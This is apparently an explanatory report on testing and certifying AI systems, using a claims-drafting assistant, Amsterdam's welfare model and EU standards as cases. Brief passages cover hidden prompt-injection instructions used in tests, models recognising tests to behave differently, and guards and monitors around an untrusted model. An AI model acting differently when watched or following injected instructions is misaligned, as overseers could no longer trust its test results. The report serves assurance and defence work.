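If a system meets each of the four requirements in 95% of cases and its failures are independent, it meets all four in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of cases. However, the separate scores can't establish that the failures are independent. Without that assumption, four equal scores would each have to be at least 98.75% to guarantee that the system meets all four requirements in 95% of cases.

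Testing the requirements on the same cases removes this uncertainty. A claims office could hide an instruction in an employer's letter, add an irrelevant medical detail, and have the assistant draft questions from the whole file. An assessor would then check whether the questions cover what the adjudicator needs to know, and whether the assistant ignored the instruction and left out the medical detail.

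Fairness needs a further step because it involves comparing groups. Suppose that effectiveness, robustness and privacy each score 95% in both group A and group B. In group A, the same claims fail all three requirements, so 95% of its members receive a draft with no fault. In group B, each failure affects a different claim, so only 85% receive a draft with no fault. Comparing the groups on each requirement separately would show no gap, although people in group B are three times as likely to receive a faulty draft.

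The same problem affects systems built from several models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a survey that applies methods from industrial engineering to AI, cites experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together. If a drafting model and a checking model each miss 10% of hidden instructions, 1% will get past both if their errors are independent, but 10% will if they always miss the same ones.

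### Attackers who adapt

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will encounter. Ordinary claims may roughly fit this assumption, but an attacker searches for an input that works. Suppose that one in a million possible prompts defeats a system. A random test of 30,000 prompts has a 97% chance of finding none of them. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, so every later attack succeeds.

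Cohen and colleagues report that stronger attackers later broke many defences for image classifiers that had seemed to work. A security test is therefore more like a privacy audit than a random sample, since it can reveal a weakness but can't show that none exists. Its result is more informative when testers also report how skilled the attackers were, how long they tried, and whether they knew the defences and could change their methods after each failure.

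### How good are the tests?

All these calculations assume that the test measures the right thing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They looked for construct validity, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of it. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Nearly half of the papers that defined what they were measuring used a contested definition, which was common for concepts such as harmlessness.

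A score can be misleading if the sample of questions is unrepresentative, even if every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A claims office makes a similar mistake if it tests a system only on files that staff found easy to close. The review covers papers published up to 2024. When two experts assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

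Errors in the answer key limit what a test can show about rare failures. If 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail 300 times in 30,000 trials. A system that scores 100% has matched the wrong answers too, which suggests that its training data included the test. The error rate can be far higher than 1%, as in τ-bench's airline tasks. A claims office would use past decisions as its answer key, some of which were mistaken or unfair.

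Some models can tell that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, the company reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz expects later models to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a prediction, but the problem for testers already exists. Suppose that a model recognises a share a of the trials and never fails in those. Only the other trials provide evidence about its normal behaviour, and the limit becomes

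p ≈ 3 / [n × (1 − a)]

If the model recognises 40% of 30,000 trials as tests, a result with no failures shows only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 6,000 cases. If it recognises all of them, the result puts no upper limit on its failure rate.

Nobody can reliably measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, because researchers mostly count the cases in which it mentions the test in its written reasoning. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, found such remarks in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without mentioning it. After publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified that seeing no failures in its tests does not prove the model reliable in other settings. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using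 real files and software, but a model may still notice an implausible hidden instruction.

### Failures over time

Reliability engineers have long estimated failure rates from imperfect records, and Pan and colleagues explain which of the engineers' statistical models suit each kind of AI data. For pass-or-fail results, a regression model can estimate how the probability of failure varies with, for example, the length of a claim file. For scores on a continuous scale, a tester can vary several conditions at once and map where performance declines. If the data include the time of each failure, models of recurrent events can estimate whether failures are becoming rarer.

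They demonstrate the last type with self-driving cars in California, whose operators had to report every time a car left autonomous mode. Their model is

expected events in a month = miles driven × exp(α + β × month)

where α sets the initial rate and β its monthly change. From December 2017 to November 2019, four companies reported 479 events:

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clearly different from no change? |
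|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | no |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | no |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further. A count of failures therefore means little without a record of use, which for an AI agent might be the number of tasks, working hours or tool calls. Waymo's rate also seemed to be falling, but its monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would have. When the researchers allowed for this clustering, the margin of error became about 1.4 times as wide, and the decline could have been due to chance.

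Pan and colleagues know of no such public record for AI agents, only collections of incidents without a record of use. The survey also recommends accelerated testing, which exposes a system to unusually hard conditions, such as corrupted files or failing tools, to find faults sooner. Testers can use the failure rate under those conditions to estimate the rate in ordinary use only if they know how often the conditions ordinarily occur.

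### Evidence from monitored use

One way to address the sample-size problem is to gather evidence while the system works. An office that handles 1,000 claims a day reaches 30,000 in a month, and because the cases are real, they avoid many of the faults of benchmarks. Staff could check every draft at first and give the system more freedom as the record grows, an approach known as staged release. This record is probably the best evidence available for common tasks whose failures are easy to see and correct.

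But during monitored use, the office can count only the failures that somebody notices. If reviewers catch half of them, the office needs 60,000 cases with no detected failures instead of 30,000. Unfairness and privacy failures are especially easy to miss, because claimants don't see the questions that other people received and may never learn that a stranger has read about their illness. Gathering evidence this way can also harm people. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, we would expect three people to be harmed in the first 30,000 cases.

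The evidence also becomes outdated, so Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes. If a smaller office handles 300 claims a day and its supplier replaces the model every 60 days, it sees only 18,000 cases per version. Even if none of them fails, the office can conclude only that the failure rate is below 1 in 6,000. Engineers can use the older data too if they treat each update as a repair and estimate whether the failure rate fell afterwards. This helps when versions improve gradually, but a new version may fail in ways that earlier ones never did.

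Monitored use is slowest to provide evidence about the cases that ordinary tests also tend to leave out. Records from years of low unemployment don't show how the system performs in a recession, and the absence of recorded attacks may only mean that nobody has tried yet. If a group makes up 1% of claimants, the office has to process three million claims to see 30,000 from that group, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 claims a day.

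## How would a system be built and maintained so that it could be certified?

A certifiable system needs stated operating conditions, thresholds fixed before testing, and a design that relies as little as possible on the language model working correctly. Its certificate also has to lapse when a change undermines the evidence behind it. Amsterdam took many of these steps with a model that screened welfare applications, but a live pilot revealed problems that earlier tests had missed. To see what each step involves, suppose an agency wants to certify an assistant like Colorado's, which drafts questions about disputed unemployment claims.

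### Operating conditions

Developers of self-driving cars state in advance the roads and weather for which they designed a car. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extends this practice to AI in general and argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model without such limits. Khlaaf proposes five categories to fill in. For the claims assistant, they might look like this:

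| Category | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Drafting questions about dismissals and resignations | Fraud detection, decisions, appeals |
| People | Trained adjudicators who read every draft | Claimants using the assistant themselves |
| Inputs | Typed or scanned files in English or Spanish, some containing hostile text | Handwriting, recordings, other languages |
| Protected characteristics | Differences by first language, sex, age and disability | Differences by religion, on which the agency has no data |
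| Assets | The open claim file and the policy manual | Other claimants' files, email, the internet |

Assessors then look for hazards in combinations of these entries. For example, scanning software might misread accented characters, so that the assistant asks Spanish speakers to explain contradictions that their letters don't contain. Khlaaf ranks each hazard by its probability multiplied by its severity, and repeats the calculation after every fix. Engineers can measure how often a mechanical component fails, but the probability is harder to estimate for a machine-learning model because its design determines only how it learns, not what it learns.

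The conditions must also cover permission. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, points out that a system may be able to do something that the rules forbid, and that acting outside its conditions invalidates every later guarantee. The claims assistant could summarise a file for a police officer as easily as for an adjudicator. An ordinary program should therefore check the user's role and the file's language before the model receives anything. The agency should also state the range of weekly claim numbers it has tested, because a recession could take the assistant outside its conditions even if nobody changes the software.

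### Thresholds before tests

The agency next sets a threshold for each requirement, before seeing the test results. If it waits until afterward, it can choose a measure that the assistant happens to pass. If the assistant has an independent 20% chance of passing each of five fairness measures by luck, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one.

The agency might decide on these thresholds:

- **Privacy:** the assistant never receives another claimant's file, and at most 0.5% of drafts contain a private detail that the recipient doesn't need.
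- **Fairness:** the share of faulty drafts differs by at most three percentage points between any two tested groups.
- **Robustness:** at most 5% of hidden instructions change a draft, and none can make the assistant do anything except write a draft.
- **Effectiveness:** adjudicators accept at least 80% of drafts, and their questions are at least as good as those they write unaided.

These are all hard limits, so no gain elsewhere can make up for missing one. Once the system meets them all, the agency may trade further gains on one requirement against another. It could accept a few more poor drafts in return for better privacy, because an adjudicator can rewrite a poor draft but can't undo a disclosure. These figures are invented, and a real agency would have to justify its own, partly because stricter limits require many more test cases.

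Effectiveness isn't evidence of safety. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm the intended function could cause. An assistant that asks probing questions about every absence from work may work exactly as its designers intended and still force people to disclose illnesses irrelevant to their claims.

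### Comparing designs

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the trade-off curve. Suppose that the agency tests four:

| Design | Drafts accepted | Hidden instructions that change a draft | Drafts with an unneeded private detail | Gap in faulty drafts between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
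| A: fine-tuned on past files | 91% | 4% | 1.2% | 2.5 points |
| B: retrieves the whole claim file | 88% | 3% | 0.4% | 2 points |
| C: retrieves only relevant pages | 83% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 point |
| D: as C, with a smaller model | 81% | 2% | 0.3% | 2 points |

The agency can drop D, because C is better in every column, but it should first check that chance doesn't explain D's lower scores. With 500 test drafts for each design, a two-point difference in acceptance would be weak evidence of a real difference. A is on the curve because it produces the most acceptable drafts, but it breaks the privacy limit, which leaves B and C. For every 1,000 drafts, C gives adjudicators 50 more to rewrite than B does and prevents three unneeded disclosures, or about 17 extra rewrites for each disclosure prevented. C also resists attacks better and narrows the gap between groups. No formula can settle whether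 these benefits are worth the extra staff time, but the agency can see the tradeoff in the table.

### Relieving conflicts outside the model

Designs B and C avoid much of the conflict between privacy and accuracy because they never train on claim files. The records stay in a database, and an access rule releases only the file that the adjudicator has open. Nobody has to add noise during training to protect those records, and the agency can correct or delete a record without retraining. The assistant can also look up an obscure rule about seasonal workers in the manual, so the rule doesn't have to appear in many training examples.

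The main cost of retrieval is that it may find the wrong pages. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) measured this on medical questions:

| What the models received | Correct answers | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Clean, relevant evidence | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Results of a standard search | 76.0% | 9.6% |
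| Results of a search run by an agent | 78.1% | 10.3% |

Good evidence raised accuracy by almost 21 points, but standard retrieval achieved only about an eighth of that gain. The margins of error for standard retrieval and for no documents overlap, so that small gain is uncertain. When an agent did the searching, dangerously overconfident answers were as common as with no documents (8.0%). An agency that replaces training with retrieval therefore has to test the search as carefully as the model. The agency also loses useful precedents, because the access rule hides similar past cases.

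Collecting less data is a simpler way to protect privacy. If the agency asks about health on its claim form only when a claimant left work because of illness, most files will contain no diagnosis to leak. But adjudicators will sometimes have to write to claimants for missing facts, which delays payment, and the agency will have less information to check whether it treats disabled people fairly.

Restricting tools limits what a successful attack can do. An assistant that can only read one file and save one draft may write a bad question because of a hidden instruction, but it can't email the file to a stranger. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of models that help to run computer networks, recommends narrowly defined tools, independent checks before an action takes effect, and a way to undo it. It finds that reliability depends critically on these controls,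 especially as a model gets closer to being able to make changes. The controls take staff time. If a person needs 30 seconds to send each approved draft, 1,000 drafts a day require about one full-time employee.

The assistant can also abstain and pass a difficult case to staff. This reduces errors only if its confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and it can create a new kind of unfairness. Suppose that cases handled with the assistant take three days and cases passed to staff take 14. If the assistant passes on 10% of claims from native English speakers and 30% from everyone else, the average waits are 4.1 and 6.3 days. The drafts may be equally good for both groups, but the non-native speakers wait about two days longer on average for their money.

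Abstaining is also least practical in an emergency. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence systems, explains that safety engineers traditionally make a system halt when it meets conditions outside its tested range, but that a crisis may require it to keep operating. A claims office in a recession has the same problem, because stopping the assistant would leave thousands of people waiting. The office needs a simpler fallback, such as a fixed questionnaire for each reason for leaving work, and must test the fallback too.

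### Guards around an untrusted model

Access rules, restricted tools and referral to staff all make the agency less dependent on the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for this approach more generally in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. To trust a critical component, they argue, engineers must understand its behavior almost completely, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. They therefore recommend treating the model as untrusted and surrounding it with guards, which are simpler components that check its output or limit its actions. Several layers of guards keep a single failure from causing harm. The alternative, which they call the trustworthy perspective, is to seek assurance about the model itself.

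For the claims assistant, an ordinary program could check that every name and claim number in a draft appears in the open file, that the manual contains every rule the draft cites, and that the draft is addressed to a party in the case. Engineers can test such a program thoroughly without knowing how the language model works.

Some guards need to use AI themselves. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby accept this if the guard differs enough from the system it checks. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports a similar point from an engineer in telecommunications, who said that separate AI systems should produce the code and the guardrails, just as developers should not test their own work.

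This approach is difficult to apply to many open-ended tasks because nobody can write a simple check for them. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that when a general-purpose model does office work, correctness is hard both to specify and to check. For example, the questions "Were you aware of the attendance rule?" and "Why did you ignore the attendance rule?" would both pass every check on names, rules and recipients, but the second presumes that the claimant is guilty. A guard that examines one draft at a time also can't detect that the assistant asks one group harsher questions than another. Guards can therefore do a lot for privacy and robustness to attack, but much less for fairness and effectiveness.

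Guards can also fail. After a configuration error put Anthropic's models on the internet in 2026, only the models' own behaviour could have prevented the break-ins. Bloomfield and Rushby welcome improvements to models but conclude that engineers should stop trying to align them and concentrate on using AI safely. Their argument for guards is strong, but it doesn't justify abandoning alignment, because models have to behave well wherever no guard can check them.

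### The safety case

The agency now has to explain why its evidence justifies using the assistant. It does so in a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument explains why those facts support the claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests a top-level claim that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk, within a defined scope and throughout its life. The agency would divide this into narrower claims until it could support each one directly. One branch on privacy might read:

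- **Claim:** no draft reveals information from another claimant's file.
- **Argument:** the model can't reveal what it has never received, and it receives no other claimant's file in training or in use.
- **Evidence about training:** the supplier's training records, and database logs showing that no claim files left the agency.
- **Evidence about use:** the database's access settings, a log of every file the assistant opened, and a test in which security staff tried to reach 500 other files through it.

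A reviewer should look for ways the claim could be false even if all the evidence is true. Here, a clerk might have put one person's medical letter in another's file. The agency could respond by comparing the name and claim number on every page with those of the file, or by narrowing the claim to exclude misfiled pages.

This branch relies on limits that engineers impose from outside, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Lee and colleagues distinguish these limits from those that rest on the model's training. If the agency instead gave the assistant access to every file and trained it to refuse questions about other people, the argument would need thousands of trials rather than an inspection of the access settings, and a new kind of attack could still defeat it.

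The branch on effectiveness needs a comparison, such as showing that adjudicators write questions at least as good with the assistant as without it. Lee and colleagues note that the baseline in such arguments is often a human process that nobody has certified. In Colorado, whether the assistant appeared to help depended on whether the baseline was past files or unaided adjudicators. A weaker type of argument in their classification is that a system is safe because it follows a recognised framework. Without separate evidence that systems built this way are safe, this shows only that the agency followed the framework.

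### Pilots, incidents and recertification

Before the assistant affects anyone, the agency can run it in the background and compare its drafts with the questions that adjudicators actually send. It can then randomly assign real claims to adjudicators with and without the assistant. Unless it keeps the group without the assistant throughout the pilot, the agency could mistake a change in the kinds of claims arriving for an effect of the software.

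The agency also has to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to respond. One confirmed disclosure from another claimant's file should stop the assistant immediately, because it disproves a claim in the safety case. A gap of more than three points in a monthly sample might lead to a review rather than a shutdown, since a small sample can produce that gap by chance. Reports should include the number of drafts as well as the number of failures, and claimants need a way to report problems that staff can't see.

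Safety cases make it easier to decide which changes void a certificate, because the agency can trace each change to the claims it affects:

| Change | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|
| New model version | Void until the agency repeats its tests of all four requirements. The evidence about file access remains useful. |
| New tool, such as email | Void, because a hidden instruction could now send a file outside the agency. |
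| New user group, such as claimants | Void, because no adjudicator would check the output. |
| New law or revised manual | Suspended for the affected claims until the agency has tested them. |
| New colour scheme on the screen | None. |

A new model version needs the full set of tests because retraining can weaken behaviour that nobody meant to change. Lee and colleagues warn that outside suppliers may update a model without notice, so the agency needs either a contract that fixes the version or a model it runs itself. However, a fixed version misses later improvements, including better resistance to new attacks. Assurance methods may also lag behind deployment, and one practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* put them two to four steps behind.

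Certifiers of aircraft and medical devices can assume much more than certifiers of general-purpose models can. They assess a particular design for a stated purpose, and Khlaaf observes that aviation has no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. Lee and colleagues add that traditional engineering relies on the same input producing the same output, on well-understood components and, in aircraft, on software that stays frozen after certification. These assumptions allow much stricter standards. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would require about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Certifiers can accept that an aircraft meets the limit only because they know how it works. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, nobody can fully explain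 its behaviour, and its supplier may replace it within months.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam followed a similar process in a real welfare office. Its Smart Check model scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigators to examine. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw obtained the code and test results and described the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Investigations can include demands for bank records and unannounced home visits, and more than half found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of its investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers.

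The designers chose a type of model whose predictions people can explain, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age. According to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's own public description, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the decision. The city also consulted a council that represented benefit recipients. *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues, 2024) recommends consulting the people a system will affect so that developers can identify concerns early. The city dropped some variables on the council's advice, but the council still asked it to abandon the project. The council considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

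For fairness, the city compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

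The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by that measure, but its flags were less reliable for Dutch citizens by the other.

To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse for applications that had not. This weakened the link the model had learned between migration and error, and the gap nearly disappeared in tests. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction addressed only nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that it increased one measure of bias against full-time parents.

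In 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Part of the problem was probably distribution shift. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the model's cut-off score was probably too low. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but might not have removed the new bias.

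The pilot may also have been too small to measure that bias reliably. Suppose half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, it would do so about one time in 30. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing the same applications.

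Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely rule out discrimination and would have liked about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 and later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. By then the project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. The pilot served its purpose because, before the city adopted the model permanently, it exposed a failure that the offline tests had missed.

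The records were less satisfactory. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not fully reproduce its own results. Its register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases. A safety case would have based both claims on the early tests, and the pilot results would then have refuted them.

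The process was still unfair after the pilot ended, because the city went back to its caseworkers, who, by its own analysis, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens. By June 2025, the city had postponed its promised report on caseworker bias several times.

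## What do today's laws, standards and certificates cover?

European law addresses parts of all four requirements, but no law, standard or certificate appears to require a test of all four together. The EU's AI Act sets duties on bias, accuracy, robustness and security for high-risk systems. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, and most of the technical standards for meeting them are unfinished. The Act leaves privacy mainly to data protection law. Organisations can already buy certificates, but each covers a different part of the problem.

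### Duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose use could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits are also high-risk. But an assistant that only drafts questions might avoid these duties, because the Act exempts systems that only prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. The provider decides whether this exemption applies. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, so a benefits agency can be one.

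Fairness falls mainly under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

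Under Article 9, providers choosing measures to reduce risk must also consider how the Act's requirements interact and strike an appropriate balance between them. The Act doesn't define an appropriate balance. For example, if an agency removes personal details from its files and the assistant then serves a small community worse, the agency has to consider that effect, but no rule limits its size.

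Effectiveness gets the least attention. A provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the provider doesn't have to show that people work better with the system than without it. The Colorado assistant could therefore satisfy Article 15 without improving adjudicators' work.

The main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires a legal basis for using personal data, limits their use to stated purposes, and allows only the data necessary for those purposes. These rules cover more than differential privacy but are less precise, because they don't set a maximum leakage rate or a value of ε.

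A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

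### Sensitive data for detecting bias

An agency can't compare how a system treats religious groups without some data on religion, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. Article 10 of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data would not work. Providers had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

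The Digital Omnibus amended this rule. The Commission's proposal would have extended the permission to organisations that merely use a system, and to systems and models outside the high-risk category. One point of debate was whether the processing had to be strictly necessary or only necessary. A claims office has to check the adopted wording on both points before it collects any data.

Wider permission would help a hospital or claims office that buys its system from a supplier, because the buyer sees outcomes that the supplier doesn't. But the exception only lifts a ban, so the buyer would still have to obtain the data and deal with missing answers and mistaken estimates. The buyer doesn't need the exception to compare outcomes by age or sex, which are not among the GDPR's special categories. Disability usually falls within those categories because it reveals something about a person's health.

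### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft or tampering, and evaluate them, including with simulated attacks.

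A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. One of its commitments concerns who manages systemic risk inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people they assign enough staff, money, information and computing power.

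None of this shows that a model drafts fair questions or keeps a claimant's illness out of a letter. The Act leaves these matters to whoever builds a high-risk system on the model. An agency is then responsible for a component it did not train, and has only the developer's documents to rely on.

### How a harmonised standard works

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness but gives no numbers. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail, and the European Commission described how they are written in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write a standard. For AI, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee of experts drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but they can't vote or dictate the technical content.

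The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. If it approves, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but they do not get the presumption.

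European Parliament Research notes that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice gives no presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the standards most relevant to the four requirements stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Subject | Article | Standard | State |
|---|---|---|---|
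| Provider's quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | In force, reference published in October |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft, German consultation ended in November |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Draft, consultation opened in October |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18229-4 | Project started in August |
| Robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-5 | Project started in August |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft, consultation opened in May |

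The only finished standard in the table covers the provider's organisation. Its draft version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, sets requirements for a quality management system that spans an AI system's whole life cycle. A provider that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity for its procedures, but not for the fairness or robustness of the resulting systems.

### The draft on bias

The bias draft covers biased data and bias from design choices, according to the German standards institute's listing, *Artificial Intelligence* (DIN, 2026). Under the draft, Napolitano writes, providers must identify the groups at risk, starting from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, then choose and justify a fairness measure for each risk. They must also set their tolerances before testing and record all of this in a "bias profile" in the system's technical documentation. The draft accepts that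 no system can do best on every fairness measure at once.

The provider also has to show that the system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until a test proves otherwise. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of up to five percentage points between two groups' approval rates. It tests 200 people per group and measures a gap of three points, with rates around 60%. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, so a provider that presumed fairness would find no problem. But the true gap could plausibly be as large as 11 points, so the provider has not shown that it is within the tolerance. If the measured gap stayed at three points, the provider would need to test about 3,250 people per group to show this with 95% confidence.

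This is an improvement on the tests that companies usually publish. Its main weakness is that it requires providers to test the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. A provider could therefore complete the mandatory steps without a live pilot like the one that exposed the new bias in Amsterdam's welfare model.

### The drafts on robustness and security

The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, addresses poisoned training data, tampered models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. It has separate sections on adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, acceptance criteria and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. The confidentiality tests cover part of privacy, but not an agent telling an authorised user too much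 without any attack.

The draft states that it can't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use another and justify the choice in their documentation. That flexibility is sensible because defences quickly become outdated, but it makes compliant systems hard to compare. Threats specific to generative models take up about one of the draft's more than 50 pages, which is little for a general-purpose assistant that reads hostile letters.

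Standards for accuracy and robustness (resistance to ordinary faults) are much further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start date for work on both. The bias project took almost two years to reach public consultation. At that pace, the robustness draft would arrive in mid-2028, after the high-risk duties for hiring and benefits have started. The committee may move faster if it can reuse earlier work.

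When the robustness standard does appear, it may be too general to give much guidance. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable and against which changes, so a tester has to specify both first. For a claims assistant, the tester might require that the share of usable drafts not fall when scans are poor or a statute has changed. The planned standards aim to cover all uses, so the paper proposes several layers of standards, with more specific ones for particular contexts.

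### Who writes the rules

CEN and CENELEC have shortened their procedure to save time. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), if national members approve a draft at the consultation stage, the organisations can skip the final vote. They then deal with any comments in the next version. A disability group that objects to a fairness measure during consultation may therefore have to wait until the second edition for its objection to be addressed.

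Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained that a few large companies dominate the drafting of standards and that the public can't find out who the experts work for. The Commission replied that it doesn't hold documents showing the experts' affiliations. Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she also encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent.

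Openness matters more for bias than for most technical subjects because the choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates determines who bears a system's mistakes. Engineers can settle among themselves how to measure the strength of a cable. *Standardised bias?* therefore questions whether it is feasible and legitimate to settle matters of fundamental rights through standards.

### The dispute over self-assessment

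Most providers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and welfare will carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems and many regulated products must be assessed by an outside body, whose certificates last at most four years for the biometric systems and five for the products. Napolitano objects that a provider of a hiring tool can choose the fairness measure, set the tolerance, run the test and judge the result. The bias profile goes only to the authorities, so rejected applicants never learn what the provider considered acceptable.

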